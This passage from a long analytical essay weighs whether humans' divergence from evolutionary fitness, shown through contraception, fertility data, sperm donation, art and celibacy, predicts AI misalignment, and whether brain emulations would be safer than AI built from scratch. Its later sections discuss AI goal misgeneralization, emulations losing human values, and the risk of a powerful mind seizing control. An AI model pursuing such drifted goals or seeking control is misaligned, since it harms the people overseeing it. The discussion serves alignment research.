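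In the same exchange, Sotala separated two claims that he thinks people confuse. He accepts that a motive may have quite different effects when conditions change, whatever its original purpose, but not that human history shows AI behaviour will by default diverge catastrophically from its intended goal. The commenter thought the first claim was enough to justify the alarm, because a broad motive can produce entirely new behaviour. People have always feared disease and death, but only recently could they wipe out smallpox, and they did so without acquiring a new desire. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the motive and might have welcomed the result. So the same motives can lead to new conduct that is welcome, and the example of contraception doesn't establish how often new conduct will be unwelcome.

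### Learning within a lifetime

Pope's objection doesn't depend on what evolution selected for. Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, argues that the genome doesn't contain a person's values and has no direct access to the thoughts that make them up. It builds a brain with a way of learning and with reward circuitry, the parts that respond to things like food or affection and strengthen whatever thoughts led to them. A person's values then form through experience. In symbols, with *V* for a person's values, *L* for their learning process, *R* for their reward circuitry, *X* for their experiences and *S* for the history of selection,

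$$P(V \mid L, R, X, S) = P(V \mid L, R, X)$$

Anyone who knew the first three would learn nothing more about the person's values from the history of selection, because evolution affects those values only through the brain it built.

Pope therefore compares AI training with a person's learning. Training adjusts the network that does the thinking, just as experience adjusts the connections in a brain. Selection instead adjusts a genome, which has far fewer parameters than either. Human learning also provides much more evidence. There are billions of people with different brains and upbringings, and researchers can observe them and run experiments, but humans evolved only once, under conditions that are hard to reconstruct. Pope roughly estimated that 60% of the evidence for predictions about an AI's goals should come from human learning, 4% from evolution and the rest from other sources. He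 later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

He also thinks selection had almost no chance of making people value fitness itself. No early human had the concept of inclusive fitness, so none could have come to value it. Selection can only act on differences between individuals, and early humans did not differ in this respect. AI developers don't face this obstacle when a system already has a concept of what they want it to value.

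Pope's argument still gives the genome a large role in shaping values. One commenter asked whether a snake with human intelligence, raised among people, would end up with values that were 96% human. Pope said no. His 4% figure was the weight he gave evolution as evidence about AI. A snake would have different reward circuitry, so the same upbringing would probably teach it to value very different things.

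He also doesn't think that people are aligned with their own rewards. Most people wouldn't press a button that stimulated their reward circuitry to the maximum but killed someone they love, because they have come to value the person and not the reward. Learning within a lifetime therefore has its own inner misalignment, but the values it produces are closely related to the experiences that formed them. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to use great power to get rid of them.

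Wei Dai and Nora Belrose disagreed about how encouraging this is. Belrose noted in the comments that people get frequent feedback during their lives about food, sex and love, and almost none about fitness. Evolution should therefore have given people values that are easy to learn, which suggests to Belrose that alignment is easy. Dai concluded instead that if a target is too hard, you can aim at an easier one. Evolution also had millions or billions of attempts, with little risk that any one failure would cause a global catastrophe. Developers can't choose a target just because it is easy to learn, since it must also remain good enough when the system is powerful.

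Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, applies the same reasoning to contraception. Pope says that each person's brain begins learning afresh, so ancient and modern people are different training runs on different data, and it isn't surprising that they behave differently. This contradicts the common view that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one, like the CoinRun agent when the coin moved. On Pope's account, contraception isn't an example of goal misgeneralization.

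This works for someone who grew up with contraception, but less well for the many women who were already adults when the pill went on sale in 1960 and began using it. Their desires had formed without it. Pope would say, correctly, that their brains were still learning, but the new option changed their behavior without first having to change their desires.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, questions why Pope's account should reassure anyone. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he argues that if a mind's values depend entirely on what it learns from and how, an AI's values will depend heavily on the details of its training, and developers will keep using new data and methods to build more capable systems.

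Mowshowitz also argues that evolution provides some evidence. If people had turned out to pursue genetic fitness strongly and consciously, it would seem crazy not to become more optimistic, so finding that they don't should make us somewhat less optimistic. The size of that change depends on how much more likely this outcome was if optimization generally tends to produce misaligned minds than if it doesn't. Pope thinks the outcome was nearly certain either way, because evolution built learners whose rewards did not refer to fitness. If he is right, the human case provides almost no evidence about other processes. Mowshowitz's argument holds in principle, but it doesn't show that the evidence is strong.

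Kulveit shares some of Pope's scepticism about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution, but he thinks it is reasonable to compare evolution with an outer optimizer and brains with inner ones. He points out that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except ours. *Biomimetic alignment*, by a researcher who has worked on evolving neural networks, likewise asks whether evolution has already solved a biological version of the alignment problem. It's unclear how reassuring this is, because other animals may have stayed aligned only for lack of options. A squirrel, for example, can't invent contraception. Kulveit thinks human culture began a second evolutionary search with its own direction, and that nobody understands what happened well enough to draw clear lessons for AI.

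The philosopher William MacAskill raised similar doubts in a short September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thought the comparison with evolution was a good illustration of how alignment could fail, but weak support for the claim that it very probably will. Developers are trying to build systems that will pursue the intended goals in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas nobody designed evolved creatures to pursue fitness in such surroundings. Developers can also test a system in many situations, including ones designed to make it fail, and can partly inspect its internal workings. These are real advantages, but Soares would say they help only if the tests resemble the conditions in which the system eventually has power.

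### What would change for emulation

If Cannell is right, evolution did not fail to align humans, so such a failure can't be a reason to distrust a copy of one. But the success he describes is the population's, and few of its members were aiming for it, whereas an emulation is one person. A lone emulation with enormous power would resemble his medieval magician, because no population would average out its individual faults. His argument better supports a society of many emulated people in which nobody is far ahead of the others.

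Gene copies would also be a strange way to judge emulations, which have no DNA. If everyone moved into computers and left no biological descendants, the number of human gene copies would eventually fall to zero. By Cannell's measure, that would be the kind of total failure he says has never happened, even though everyone involved might be delighted with it. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this debate, asks why people would keep DNA if another format suited them better.

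Sotala's argument would help the case for emulation more directly. If people have kept the motives that selection gave them, even after farming, industry and contraception, then human motives are fairly durable, and an accurate copy would start with the same ones. But the smallpox example shows that lasting motives can produce new conduct, so we would still have to worry about how the copy would behave with new powers.

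If Pope is right, someone deciding whether to trust an emulation of a particular woman could study her and ignore how natural selection shaped humans. But Pope also says that people keep training throughout their lives, and an emulation that worked like her brain would keep learning in surroundings unlike any she had known. He expects that most people's values would stay recognizable if only their abilities increased. He is less confident about what people would do if they could modify their own minds, and thinks many would do so recklessly and harm themselves.

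## What human behaviour shows about the pursuit of fitness

Soares says people don't try to maximize their fitness, and Cannell answers by pointing to the size of the human population. Neither compares the number of descendants people leave with the number they could leave. Anthropologists and demographers have tried to measure the difference since the 1980s, partly because they disagreed about whether evolution could explain behaviour in rich countries at all.

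### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, argued that organisms are "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. Selection works over generations, so it can't adjust what one animal does in one situation. The animal acts on the traits it inherited. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins. If taste maximized fitness, these people would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

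In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides argue that inherited behaviour should still work to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones in the respects that matter to the adaptation. A fear of heights is as useful on a balcony as on a cliff, but a taste for sugar is less useful when sugar is easy to buy.

Human behavioural ecologists, who study how people's behaviour affects survival and reproduction, assumed that people are flexible enough to find fitness-maximizing behaviour in most surroundings, and measured fertility to check. Some evolutionary psychologists dismissed this as "counting babies". Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, defend measuring fertility. They agree with Tooby and Cosmides that nobody has a general-purpose mechanism for maximizing fitness, and say most behavioural ecologists agree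 too. But they argue that when new conditions change people's behaviour, the new behaviour is maladaptive only if it reduces fitness, and that only fertility data can show whether it does.

So the two camps largely agree with Soares about motives, but they disagree about whether people who want other things still leave about as many descendants as they can.

### Status, sex and children

In many small-scale societies, richer and higher-ranking men have more children, although *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes plenty of exceptions. In industrial societies the link is often missing. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, looked for the reason in a survey of men in Quebec. He counted their children, and he also estimated how many conceptions their sex lives would have produced without contraception.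 Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, gives the formula for this number of potential conceptions:

$$\text{NPC} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p)^{P_i}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of women a man slept with in some period, *p* is the chance of conception each time he has sex with one of them, and *P*ᵢ is the number of times he had sex with partner *i*. If *p* is 3%, having sex 100 times with one woman gives 0.95 expected conceptions, while having sex ten times with each of ten women gives 2.6. Having more partners adds more than having sex more often with the same partner, because a woman who is already pregnant can't conceive again.

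After controlling for age, Pérusse found a correlation of 0.00 between men's status and their actual number of children. The correlation between status and potential conceptions was 0.16, and 0.63 among unmarried men in their thirties. He concluded that high-status men would still have more children if it weren't for contraception and monogamy.

The evidence that status predicts potential fertility is weaker than Pérusse's summary suggests. He reports that status accounts for as much as 62% of the variation in potential fertility, but a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3%, so the 62% figure can't describe the whole sample. Pérusse calls the sample representative, but according to Kanazawa, it consisted of 433 white French-speaking men whom Pérusse found through the acquaintances of students at two universities, and some of the subgroups contained only 8 or 14 men.

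Kanazawa repeated the test with the General Social Survey, which interviews a representative sample of American adults. Among 3,181 men, those with higher incomes reported more sexual partners and more frequent sex, after he controlled for age, race, religion and marriage. But they did not have more children (the correlation between income and number of children was about −0.02). This is what we would expect if status still leads to sex but sex no longer reliably leads to children. The link between income and sex was weak, though. Income and all the controls together explained only 4% of the variation in lifetime partners, and the data were self-reported.

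Later work with population registers weakens the claim that success no longer brings children. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* uses test scores from military conscription and compares brothers, which removes much of the effect of family background. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.58 fewer children than men with average scores, and men in the highest-scoring group had 0.14 more. Barclay and Kolk (2019) followed 405,427 Swedish men to the age of 40 or older in *The Influence of Health in Early Adulthood on Male Fertility*, and found that men who had been physically fit and of normal weight as conscripts had the most children. Among the Chilean women in *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, however, those of higher social position had fewer children.

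We can't tell from any of these patterns whether anyone is maximizing fitness. A healthy Swede may have slightly more children than his brother but still far fewer than he could afford to raise.

### Small families and later generations

A small family might still be the best strategy if it gives each child a better start. Suppose a parent has *n* children, and each of them goes on to have *f*(*n*) children on average. The number of grandchildren is then

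$$G(n) = n \times f(n)$$

A parent who has two children, each of whom has three, ends up with six grandchildren. A parent of four whose children average one and a half each also ends up with six. Having two children therefore produces more grandchildren than having four only if doubling the number of children cuts each child's own fertility by more than half.

In 1995, Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and two colleagues used data on about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether men have the number of children that maximizes their number of grandchildren. Men who grew up with many siblings had less education and lower incomes, but this didn't reduce the number of children they had themselves. The men with the most children also had the most grandchildren, and the typical man had far fewer children than would have maximized his number of grandchildren.

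One reply is that two generations is too short for inherited wealth to increase the number of descendants. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed families for longer. They began with 13,672 people born in a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their descendants born by the end of 2009.

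Coming from a small family did help people get ahead. Those whose parents had one or two children did a third of a standard deviation better at school than those whose parents had seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university and earned more. Some of this advantage lasted for two more generations, and it was greatest in families that were already well off. But it didn't lead to more descendants in later generations.

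To estimate each person's long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues took every descendant *j*, calculated how many more children that descendant could expect to have, *v*ⱼ, and multiplied it by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, *r*ⱼ:

$$W = \sum_{j} r_j \times v_j$$

*W* rose with the number of children in a nearly straight line, all the way to the largest families, among rich and poor alike. If small families were the better strategy, *W* would have peaked at some moderate family size and then fallen. People in the study had an average of 1.7 children, far below the number that would have maximized *W*.

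The measure leaves out nieces and nephews, so it captures only part of inclusive fitness. Couples who had large families may also have been healthier or had more help, which would hide some of the disadvantage of each extra child. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) warn that this can happen in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*. But the hidden disadvantage would have to be very large for 1.7 children to be anywhere near the best number. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude that modern families are much smaller than any fitness-maximizing model would predict.

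Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder also looked at societies with high birth and death rates. Births too close together often endangered infants, but in all but one of the studies they cite, people with more births still had more surviving children. They think fertility in these societies depended largely on whether women had enough energy for another pregnancy, and little on a strategy of raising fewer, better-provided children.

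*Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) explains why greater wealth no longer leads to more children. For hunter-gatherers, wealth was mostly food, and a well-fed mother conceived again sooner, so wealthier people had more children without planning to. Money doesn't have this effect on the body. People also evolved to spend time and effort on their own skills and their children's when this was beneficial, and modern economies reward education far more than foraging rewarded practice. So people study for longer, spend more on each child and start families later.

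Some people start having children too late and have fewer than they wanted. A couple who hoped for three and had one missed their own goal and also had lower reproductive fitness, so having few children isn't always evidence that people prefer something else.

### Birth rates now and later

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to stay steady in the long run. The UN's demographers think there is an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century. In an August 2026 paper, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility has probably just fallen below the replacement rate for the first time (*Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, 2026). They expect the population to peak in 2056, three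 decades earlier than the UN does (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026).

Contraception is part of the reason birth rates have fallen. The UN estimated that 874 million of the 1.9 billion women aged 15 to 49 were using modern methods in 2021. But Kaplan and colleagues date the first big fall in European and North American birth rates to between 1880 and 1920, and in France to the start of the nineteenth century, long before the pill. Couples limited births through late marriage, withdrawal and abstinence, all of which meant giving up some of the sex they wanted. Many people therefore wanted smaller families before there was an easy way to have them, so the usual explanation, that people had sex as before but technology prevented births, accounts for only part of the decline.

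Selection might eventually reverse the trend. Stulp and colleagues point out that low death rates haven't stopped natural selection, because people still differ in how many children they have. If these differences are partly genetic, large families should become more common, as TekhneMakre expects. The economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that UN forecasts leave this out and so underestimate the future population.

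A standard formula from animal breeding gives a sense of the speed. Let *F̄* be the average number of children, Var(*F*) the variance, and *h*² the heritability, the share of the variance that comes from genes whose effects add up. If partners have similar inclinations and nothing else changes, the average in the next generation shifts by

$$\Delta \bar{F} = h^2 \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{\bar{F}}$$

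Large families contribute more people to the next generation, so average fertility tends to rise if family size is partly heritable. With an average of 1.7 children, a variance of 1.7 and a heritability of 20%, fertility would rise by 0.2 children per generation and return to replacement level in about two generations.

It is unclear whether the heritability is that high. Medical Xpress (2014) reports a study whose researchers thought people with five children would tend to have children who also had about five, but only "taking birth control out of the equation". In Uppsala, where people did use birth control, those from families of seven or more had almost the same number of children as those from families of one or two. Stulp and colleagues think some traits are probably more heritable now than they used to be, because people grow up in more similar conditions. Even so, culture can change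 fertility much faster than selection. World fertility has fallen by one child per woman since 1990, about five times the increase the formula predicts for a generation.

### A parent, an aunt and a sperm donor

Sperm donation is a better test of whether people pursue fitness than family size in rich countries, because a donor pays almost none of the cost of raising the child. Parents who have few children might be doing their best under difficult conditions, since raising children is expensive.

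Each child has a one in two chance of inheriting any particular gene copy from a parent, and a niece has a one in four chance of sharing it with her aunt. The expected number of copies each person adds to the next generation is:

| Person | Children added | Relatedness | Gene copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent of two | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Childless aunt whose help lets her sister raise two more daughters | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
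| Sperm donor with fifty children | 50 | 1/2 | 25 |

By this measure, the parent of two has only replaced herself. The aunt has done half as well, and would have to save a hundred nieces to match the donor. If her nieces would have survived without her, her love and help with homework add nothing unless they lead the nieces to have more children.

A man can realistically father fifty children by donating sperm. In 2023, a Dutch court ordered a man who had fathered more than 500 to stop donating. Yet few men ever donate. The number of donors doesn't directly measure interest, because sperm banks turn most applicants away and many countries limit the number of families per donor (in Britain, the limit is ten). But a man who cared above all about spreading his genes would try to get round these rules, and would happily pay to donate. Instead, clinics have to advertise for donors and usually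 pay them.

Adaptation execution explains this easily. No man in the distant past could have fathered a child by visiting a clinic, so there was never any selection for wanting to. Men evolved to want sex and to care for the children they knew. That care can even put some men off donating sperm, because they don't like the idea of having children who might need them and whom they will never meet. This concern helped men's children survive in the past, but here it leads men to have fewer children.

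The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker suggests in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that if birth-control pills had grown on trees in the ancestral environment, we might have evolved to fear them as we fear venomous spiders.

### Art

Contraception lets people keep the evolved pleasure of sex while avoiding pregnancy. Art is different because it isn't obvious that making or enjoying it ever had a reproductive result.

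Pinker thinks that most art is a by-product of evolution. He calls music "auditory cheesecake" because he thinks it sets off several responses that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech and picking out sounds. Nobody evolved a taste for cheesecake itself, which combines sugar and fat in a concentration that none of our ancestors encountered. If Pinker is right about music, people who devote their lives to it are pursuing something that selection never favoured.

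The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller disagrees, arguing in *The Mating Mind* (2000) that art, music and wit evolved as sexual displays, as the peacock's tail did. Making something beautiful takes skill, health and spare time, so doing it well showed a potential partner that the artist had all three. He had previously counted jazz albums, paintings and novels, and found that men had produced most of them and that output peaked in young adulthood, when competition for mates is strongest. But women had much less access to training and publishers, and young people of both sexes have careers to build, so these patterns may have other causes.

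Miller's theory also predicts that good musicians should have more success with the opposite sex. Miriam Mosing and colleagues tested this in *Did sexual selection shape human music?* (2015) by comparing the musical ability of 10,975 Swedish twins with their number of sexual partners, age at first intercourse and number of children. Most of the associations were absent or the opposite of what the theory predicts. This is evidence against the theory, but it isn't decisive, because a display that worked in a small band of hunter-gatherers may not work in a country where anyone can play a recording.

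The dispute affects how well art fits the usual argument about proxies. On Miller's view, a love of art used to correlate with fitness and is a proxy much like the desire for sex. On Pinker's view, it was never a proxy itself but a by-product of several proxies operating in a new environment. On either theory, a composer revising a quartet can want it to be good without secretly thinking about mates.

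### Celibacy and dying for a cause

Celibacy is harder to explain as the pursuit of a proxy for fitness. People who use contraception or sweeteners still get the pleasure they were after, but a priest who keeps his vows gives up sex, romantic love and children, the things we would most expect an evolved mind to pursue. To explain his behaviour this way, we have to find some other motive that outweighs all three, such as approval, belonging or obedience.

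Benefits to relatives can sometimes explain celibacy genetically. Alberto Micheli and colleagues studied about 530 households in Tibetan villages in western China for *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (2022). Families there often used to send a young son to a monastery. Men with a monk brother tended to own more yaks and have more children, probably because they had one less rival for the family's property, and parents with a monk son had more grandchildren. So celibacy can increase the number of gene copies passed on through relatives. But the parents chose it, and the benefit to them doesn't explain why a grown man keeps his vows once he could leave.

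People who die for a cause raise the same problem. Selection can favour taking risks for a group. Suppose ten men defend their village, nine gain enough standing to have 0.3 more children each, and the tenth dies and loses the two he would have had. The ten have 0.7 more children overall, so a willingness to fight could spread. This works only because most of them survive, so it doesn't explain why someone would accept certain death, unless the death saves enough relatives to satisfy Hamilton's rule. Many martyrs have died for strangers or for a doctrine.

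People often describe their causes in the language of family, such as brothers, motherlands and founding fathers, which suggests that these causes draw on feelings that evolved for kin. That may explain some of the emotion, but it explains less about the content of the ideals. Nobody in the distant past held views about the abolition of slavery or the doctrine of the Trinity, so these ideals can't have been correlated with fitness then. People learn them from one another, and a belief can gain followers by teaching and example even if some of them lose their children or their lives because of it. On this account, selection produced minds that can become devoted to what they are taught, and culture supplied the ideals. This explanation is plausible, but much harder to test than a claim about family size, because almost any ideal fits it.

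### What fertility data can settle

The evidence on individual behaviour favours Yudkowsky and Soares. Whatever their motives, people in Albuquerque and Uppsala weren't leaving as many descendants as they could, and the Uppsala data make it unlikely that small families lead to more descendants in later generations. Sperm donation supports the same conclusion, and it demands much less per child than raising a family. But these findings are about rich societies in the past century or so. They don't show that foragers departed from maximizing fitness to anything like the same degree, and Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder's review suggests that foragers didn't limit their families the way people do now.

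The same evidence barely counts against humans on Cannell's measure, the total number of gene copies. If world fertility fell to 1.5 children per woman and stayed there, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. The population would take some 30 generations, or roughly 900 years, to fall from 8 billion to 300,000, about as many as there are chimpanzees. Cannell could still call humans a success for most of that time, and heritable differences in fertility might reverse the decline long before the end.

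More fertility data won't resolve the disagreement between Cannell and Soares over whether humans are misaligned with fitness, because the answer depends on what "misaligned" describes. If it describes people's aims, humans are misaligned. If it describes how many descendants people leave compared with how many they could, humans are misaligned in modern rich countries. If it describes the size of the species, humans are not misaligned so far.

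## The reply that an emulation needs human values, not fitness

Nobody who builds an emulation will want it to pursue fitness. People who favour emulation can therefore answer the charge that they would be copying a failed product, without first settling whether evolution had a target. Their reply goes like this:

1. The designers of an emulation want a mind with human values, such as concern for other people. They don't mind how many genes it spreads.
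2. A living person's values are already in her brain, whatever process put them there.
3. A faithful copy of her brain has the same values.
4. So the copy has human values, and it makes no difference whether they match inclusive fitness.

The words "whatever process put them there" set aside the whole dispute over evolution. Let *V* be the person's values, *B* the state of her brain when engineers scan it, and *S* the history of selection. Then

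$$P(V \mid B, S) = P(V \mid B)$$

Pope made a similar claim about learning, but his claim also relied on the person's experiences and reward circuitry. For an emulation, we can leave these out of the argument too, because any effect they had on her values is already in her brain.

Engineers could have a complete scan of a person's brain and still be unable to read her values from it. They might then use what they know about human evolution to guess, for example, that she would favour her own children over strangers. Knowledge of evolution can help them predict what a copy of her would do, but it gives them no reason to expect the copy to differ from her.

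Some philosophers think the origin of our values matters for another reason. Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that leaves them without good grounds. Suppose selection made parents feel that their own children matter more than other people's, and would have done so whether or not it was true. The feeling is then poor evidence that their own children do matter more. This gives us as much reason to doubt the values of the living person and the designers as those of the copy. Dale and Saad also worry that an aligned system might become unaligned in response to such arguments, which could happen to an emulation or to any philosopher.

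### Scoring a copy by two standards

Suppose engineers emulate the brain of a 38-year-old woman who has no children and doesn't want any. She cares most about her friends and the string quartet she plays in. She froze some eggs years ago but no longer plans to use them. The engineers ask her to make 200 choices, such as whether to miss a rehearsal to visit a friend in hospital. When they ask her again a week later, she gives the same answer to 184 of them. The emulation matches her first answers on 183.

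The engineers also make a second emulation and alter it to care only about spreading her genes. It persuades a clinic to give her eggs to other couples, who then have six children, but it agrees with her on only 110 of the choices.

| | Copies of each of her genes added | Agreement with her first answers |
|---|---|---|
| The woman, a week later | 0 | 92% |
| Faithful emulation | 0 | 91.5% |
| Emulation altered to spread her genes | 3 | 55% |

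The altered emulation is the best of the three by fitness but the least like her, and her friends would say the engineers had ruined her. The faithful emulation matches her about as closely as she matches herself, which is close enough under Sandberg and Bostrom's allowance for noise. These 200 answers can't show what it would do in a situation nobody asked about.

The table counts the woman's genes because an emulation has none. In one online exchange, a commenter treated uploading as the extreme case of departing from fitness, and suggested that humans may look aligned with fitness only because they can't yet upload themselves. Another commenter called this ridiculous, since uploading may never be affordable for everyone and many people would prefer to keep having children. The first replied that even parents who want children of their own don't seem attached to the genes themselves, since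 many would accept genetic engineering that rewrote large parts of a child's genome to prevent disease, provided the child still felt like theirs.

The second commenter is probably right that some people would stay behind, but that forecast doesn't matter much to someone judging an emulation. An accurate copy, a botched copy, a copy of a nurse and a copy of a murderer all carry zero genes, so counting genes can't help us decide which of them to trust.

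### "They have our values"

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on her work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon said that emulations "have our values", though she added a "maybe" and a picture of marching soldiers. She had first explained why she thought AI built from scratch was so risky. A very intelligent agent can rearrange the world to suit its goals, and most large rearrangements would kill us. Values differ starkly even between animal species, and the range of possible values is much wider than that. Designing an AI whose goals leave room for people therefore takes great precision, whereas a copied person would start out with goals of the right general kind.

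Salamon and Shulman did not expect emulations to be the last step, because if living researchers can design AI, emulated ones can design it faster. They hoped emulation would give researchers time to design AI safely. A project four years ahead of its rivals, running its emulations at a thousand times human speed, would have 4,000 years of thinking time to work on safety. It could also restart an emulation from a saved copy if its goals began to change. Salamon joked that Big Brother could do the same, and she thought moral objections might prevent such controls. She claimed that an emulation would start with human values, but warned that competition could wear them away and that an edited brain could quickly become inhuman.

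Nick Bostrom examines the idea more sceptically in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists three supposed advantages of emulation over other AI: people would understand its abilities better, it would inherit human motives, and it would bring a slower takeoff, meaning a slower rise from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it. He isn't convinced by any of them as they stand. We know a lot about what human minds can do, but not how one would respond to changes meant to improve it, and careful programmers might design an AI to be easier to understand. He also sees no clear reason to expect a slower takeoff.

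Bostrom says an emulation is far from guaranteed to inherit the original person's motives, because capturing a person's values might require a very accurate emulation. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, adds that this might take more accuracy than making an emulation that can do useful work. If so, a company could own an emulation that did the accounts perfectly but had lost some of the original person's conscience, and the company might have little reason to check.

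Bostrom doubts that even a perfect copy would be very safe. People can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel, and it is hard to predict how even an exceptionally good person would act with superhuman intelligence and a chance to rule the world. He accepts that an emulation would be more likely to have humanlike motives than an AI that might care only about paperclips or the digits of pi. Bostrom has these doubts even though he judges emulations by human standards rather than by fitness, as the reply says we should.

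He also points out that AI built from scratch would eventually be more powerful than emulations, so a world that developed emulations first would have to survive two dangerous transitions. Let *r*ₑ be the risk of catastrophe when emulations arrive, *r*ₐ the risk when AI arrives in a world without emulations, and *r*ₐ′ the risk when AI arrives in a world that already has them. Getting emulations first is safer only if

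$$r_e + (1 - r_e)\,r_a' < r_a$$

If AI would carry a 30% risk without emulations, and creating emulations carries a 10% risk, the emulations would have to cut the later risk from AI to below about 22% to lower the total risk. If AI carried only an 8% risk without emulations, creating them would raise the total risk no matter how much they helped. Bostrom therefore thinks this route should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI.

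*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of how neuroscience might help make AI safer, repeats Bostrom's three advantages and notes that inherited motives could include aggression and a desire for power. But it points out that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives. By that standard, a critic has to show that a copied person would be about as dangerous as an AI whose goals came from training, not just that people have serious faults.

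*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls the safety case for emulation weak, partly because emulations aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI. It also argues that they probably wouldn't teach us much about human values that we couldn't learn more easily from living people and language models. That may be true, but the reply doesn't depend on learning about human values, because an emulation is supposed to have them even if nobody can describe them.

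### Why a partial copy may be worse than none

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Daniel Eth (2017) is more optimistic than Bostrom. He compares three ways of making a machine as intelligent as a person: programming it from the ground up, borrowing features of the brain's design (neuromorphic AI), and copying a particular person's brain. Programmers starting from the ground up have to work out how to give a machine any chosen set of values. They also have to specify values like fairness and happiness in a form the machine can understand, which Eth thinks would be enormously difficult. Copying a brain avoids both tasks, and the copy comes with safeguards such as compassion, at least if the person copied is compassionate.

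*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) takes the opposite view, treating uploads as no less worrying than AIs. One reason it gives for pessimism about AI is that human values are inconsistent and keep changing, so nobody can understand them well enough to program them into a machine. This is a serious problem for a programmer who has to write the values down, but not for someone copying a brain, because the copy includes the inconsistencies. If the quartet player believes in keeping promises but often cancels dinner to rehearse, her copy will too. The paper's other worry is that a mind without human weaknesses might lose its loyalty to humanity. Copying doesn't remove that danger, since a mind could start with human values and lose them later.

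Eth expects safety to follow a J-shaped curve as machines become more like human brains, first falling and then rising, with neuromorphic AI near the bottom. Borrowing more of the brain's design makes a machine messier and therefore harder to align with chosen values, and only a machine that closely resembles a human brain brings human values with it. Bostrom agrees that neuromorphic AI may be especially unsafe, and fears that research on emulation would produce it before it produced an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving roughly 5% to 95% of them would be quite bad.

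Nobody has measured this curve, and the percentages are only a way of stating an opinion. But the shape is plausible, because kindness wouldn't increase in proportion to how much of a brain engineers copied. A copy of three quarters of a kind woman's brain might have her ability to plan and none of her affection for her friends. The argument from inherited values therefore supports finishing an emulation much more strongly than starting one.

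Eth thinks small mistakes in a nearly complete copy might not matter much, because living brains cope with small disturbances. Psychologists and psychiatrists could also look for antisocial tendencies in an emulation, whereas they have no experience with nonhuman minds. A single bad emulation would be unlikely to seize control straight away, since billions of people already have human-level intelligence and none of them has managed it.

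Eth would choose unusually intelligent and ethical people to upload. He expects public opinion to help somewhat, because more people would want to upload someone better than themselves than someone worse. But if companies chose whom to copy, they would look for profitable workers, and he thinks this pressure would probably be much stronger than public opinion. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) also argues that the choice of the first person to upload matters, since the emulation would begin with that person's character and values. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts Eth's proposal with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view that an emulation may be less moral than its original, because its surroundings and abilities would be so different.

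### One mind on the side of another

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) presents a modest and an ambitious version of the claim that a fast copy could be aligned with its slower original. The modest version, of which Wyeth is confident, is that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. Even if it became all-powerful, it would want her kept alive and well rather than taken apart for raw materials. The ambitious version is that an emulation could be almost perfectly aligned with its original, and could even act purely for her benefit. Wyeth thinks this is roughly true of some people but not others, and expects the alignment to weaken with time. An emulation would have to keep studying its original just to maintain an accurate picture of her goals.

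An exact copy might not be on its original's side because many values are indexical, meaning that they refer to the person who holds them. Suppose the quartet player wants to be the friend her neighbour confides in. Her emulation wants to be that friend too, and the neighbour has only one free evening, so their identical values bring them into conflict. They would not conflict if both simply wanted the neighbour to have somebody to talk to. Similarly, an exact copy of a selfish man would be selfish on its own behalf, possibly at his expense. Wyeth hopes that such values can be "re-centered" on the emulation, but accepts that this could fail for people whose values are mostly about themselves.

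The argument shows that if emulation is possible, alignment between unequal minds is possible in principle. Most people care about their own future, and it would be surprising if none of them extended that care to a copy, or to the person they were copied from. But no emulation exists, and some of Wyeth's confidence comes from imagining how one particular person would behave. The argument also leaves open whether anyone could align an AI that wasn't a copy. Wyeth suspects that nobody could, and that any AI perfectly aligned with a person would have to contain an emulation of that person.

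### Dealing the same hand again

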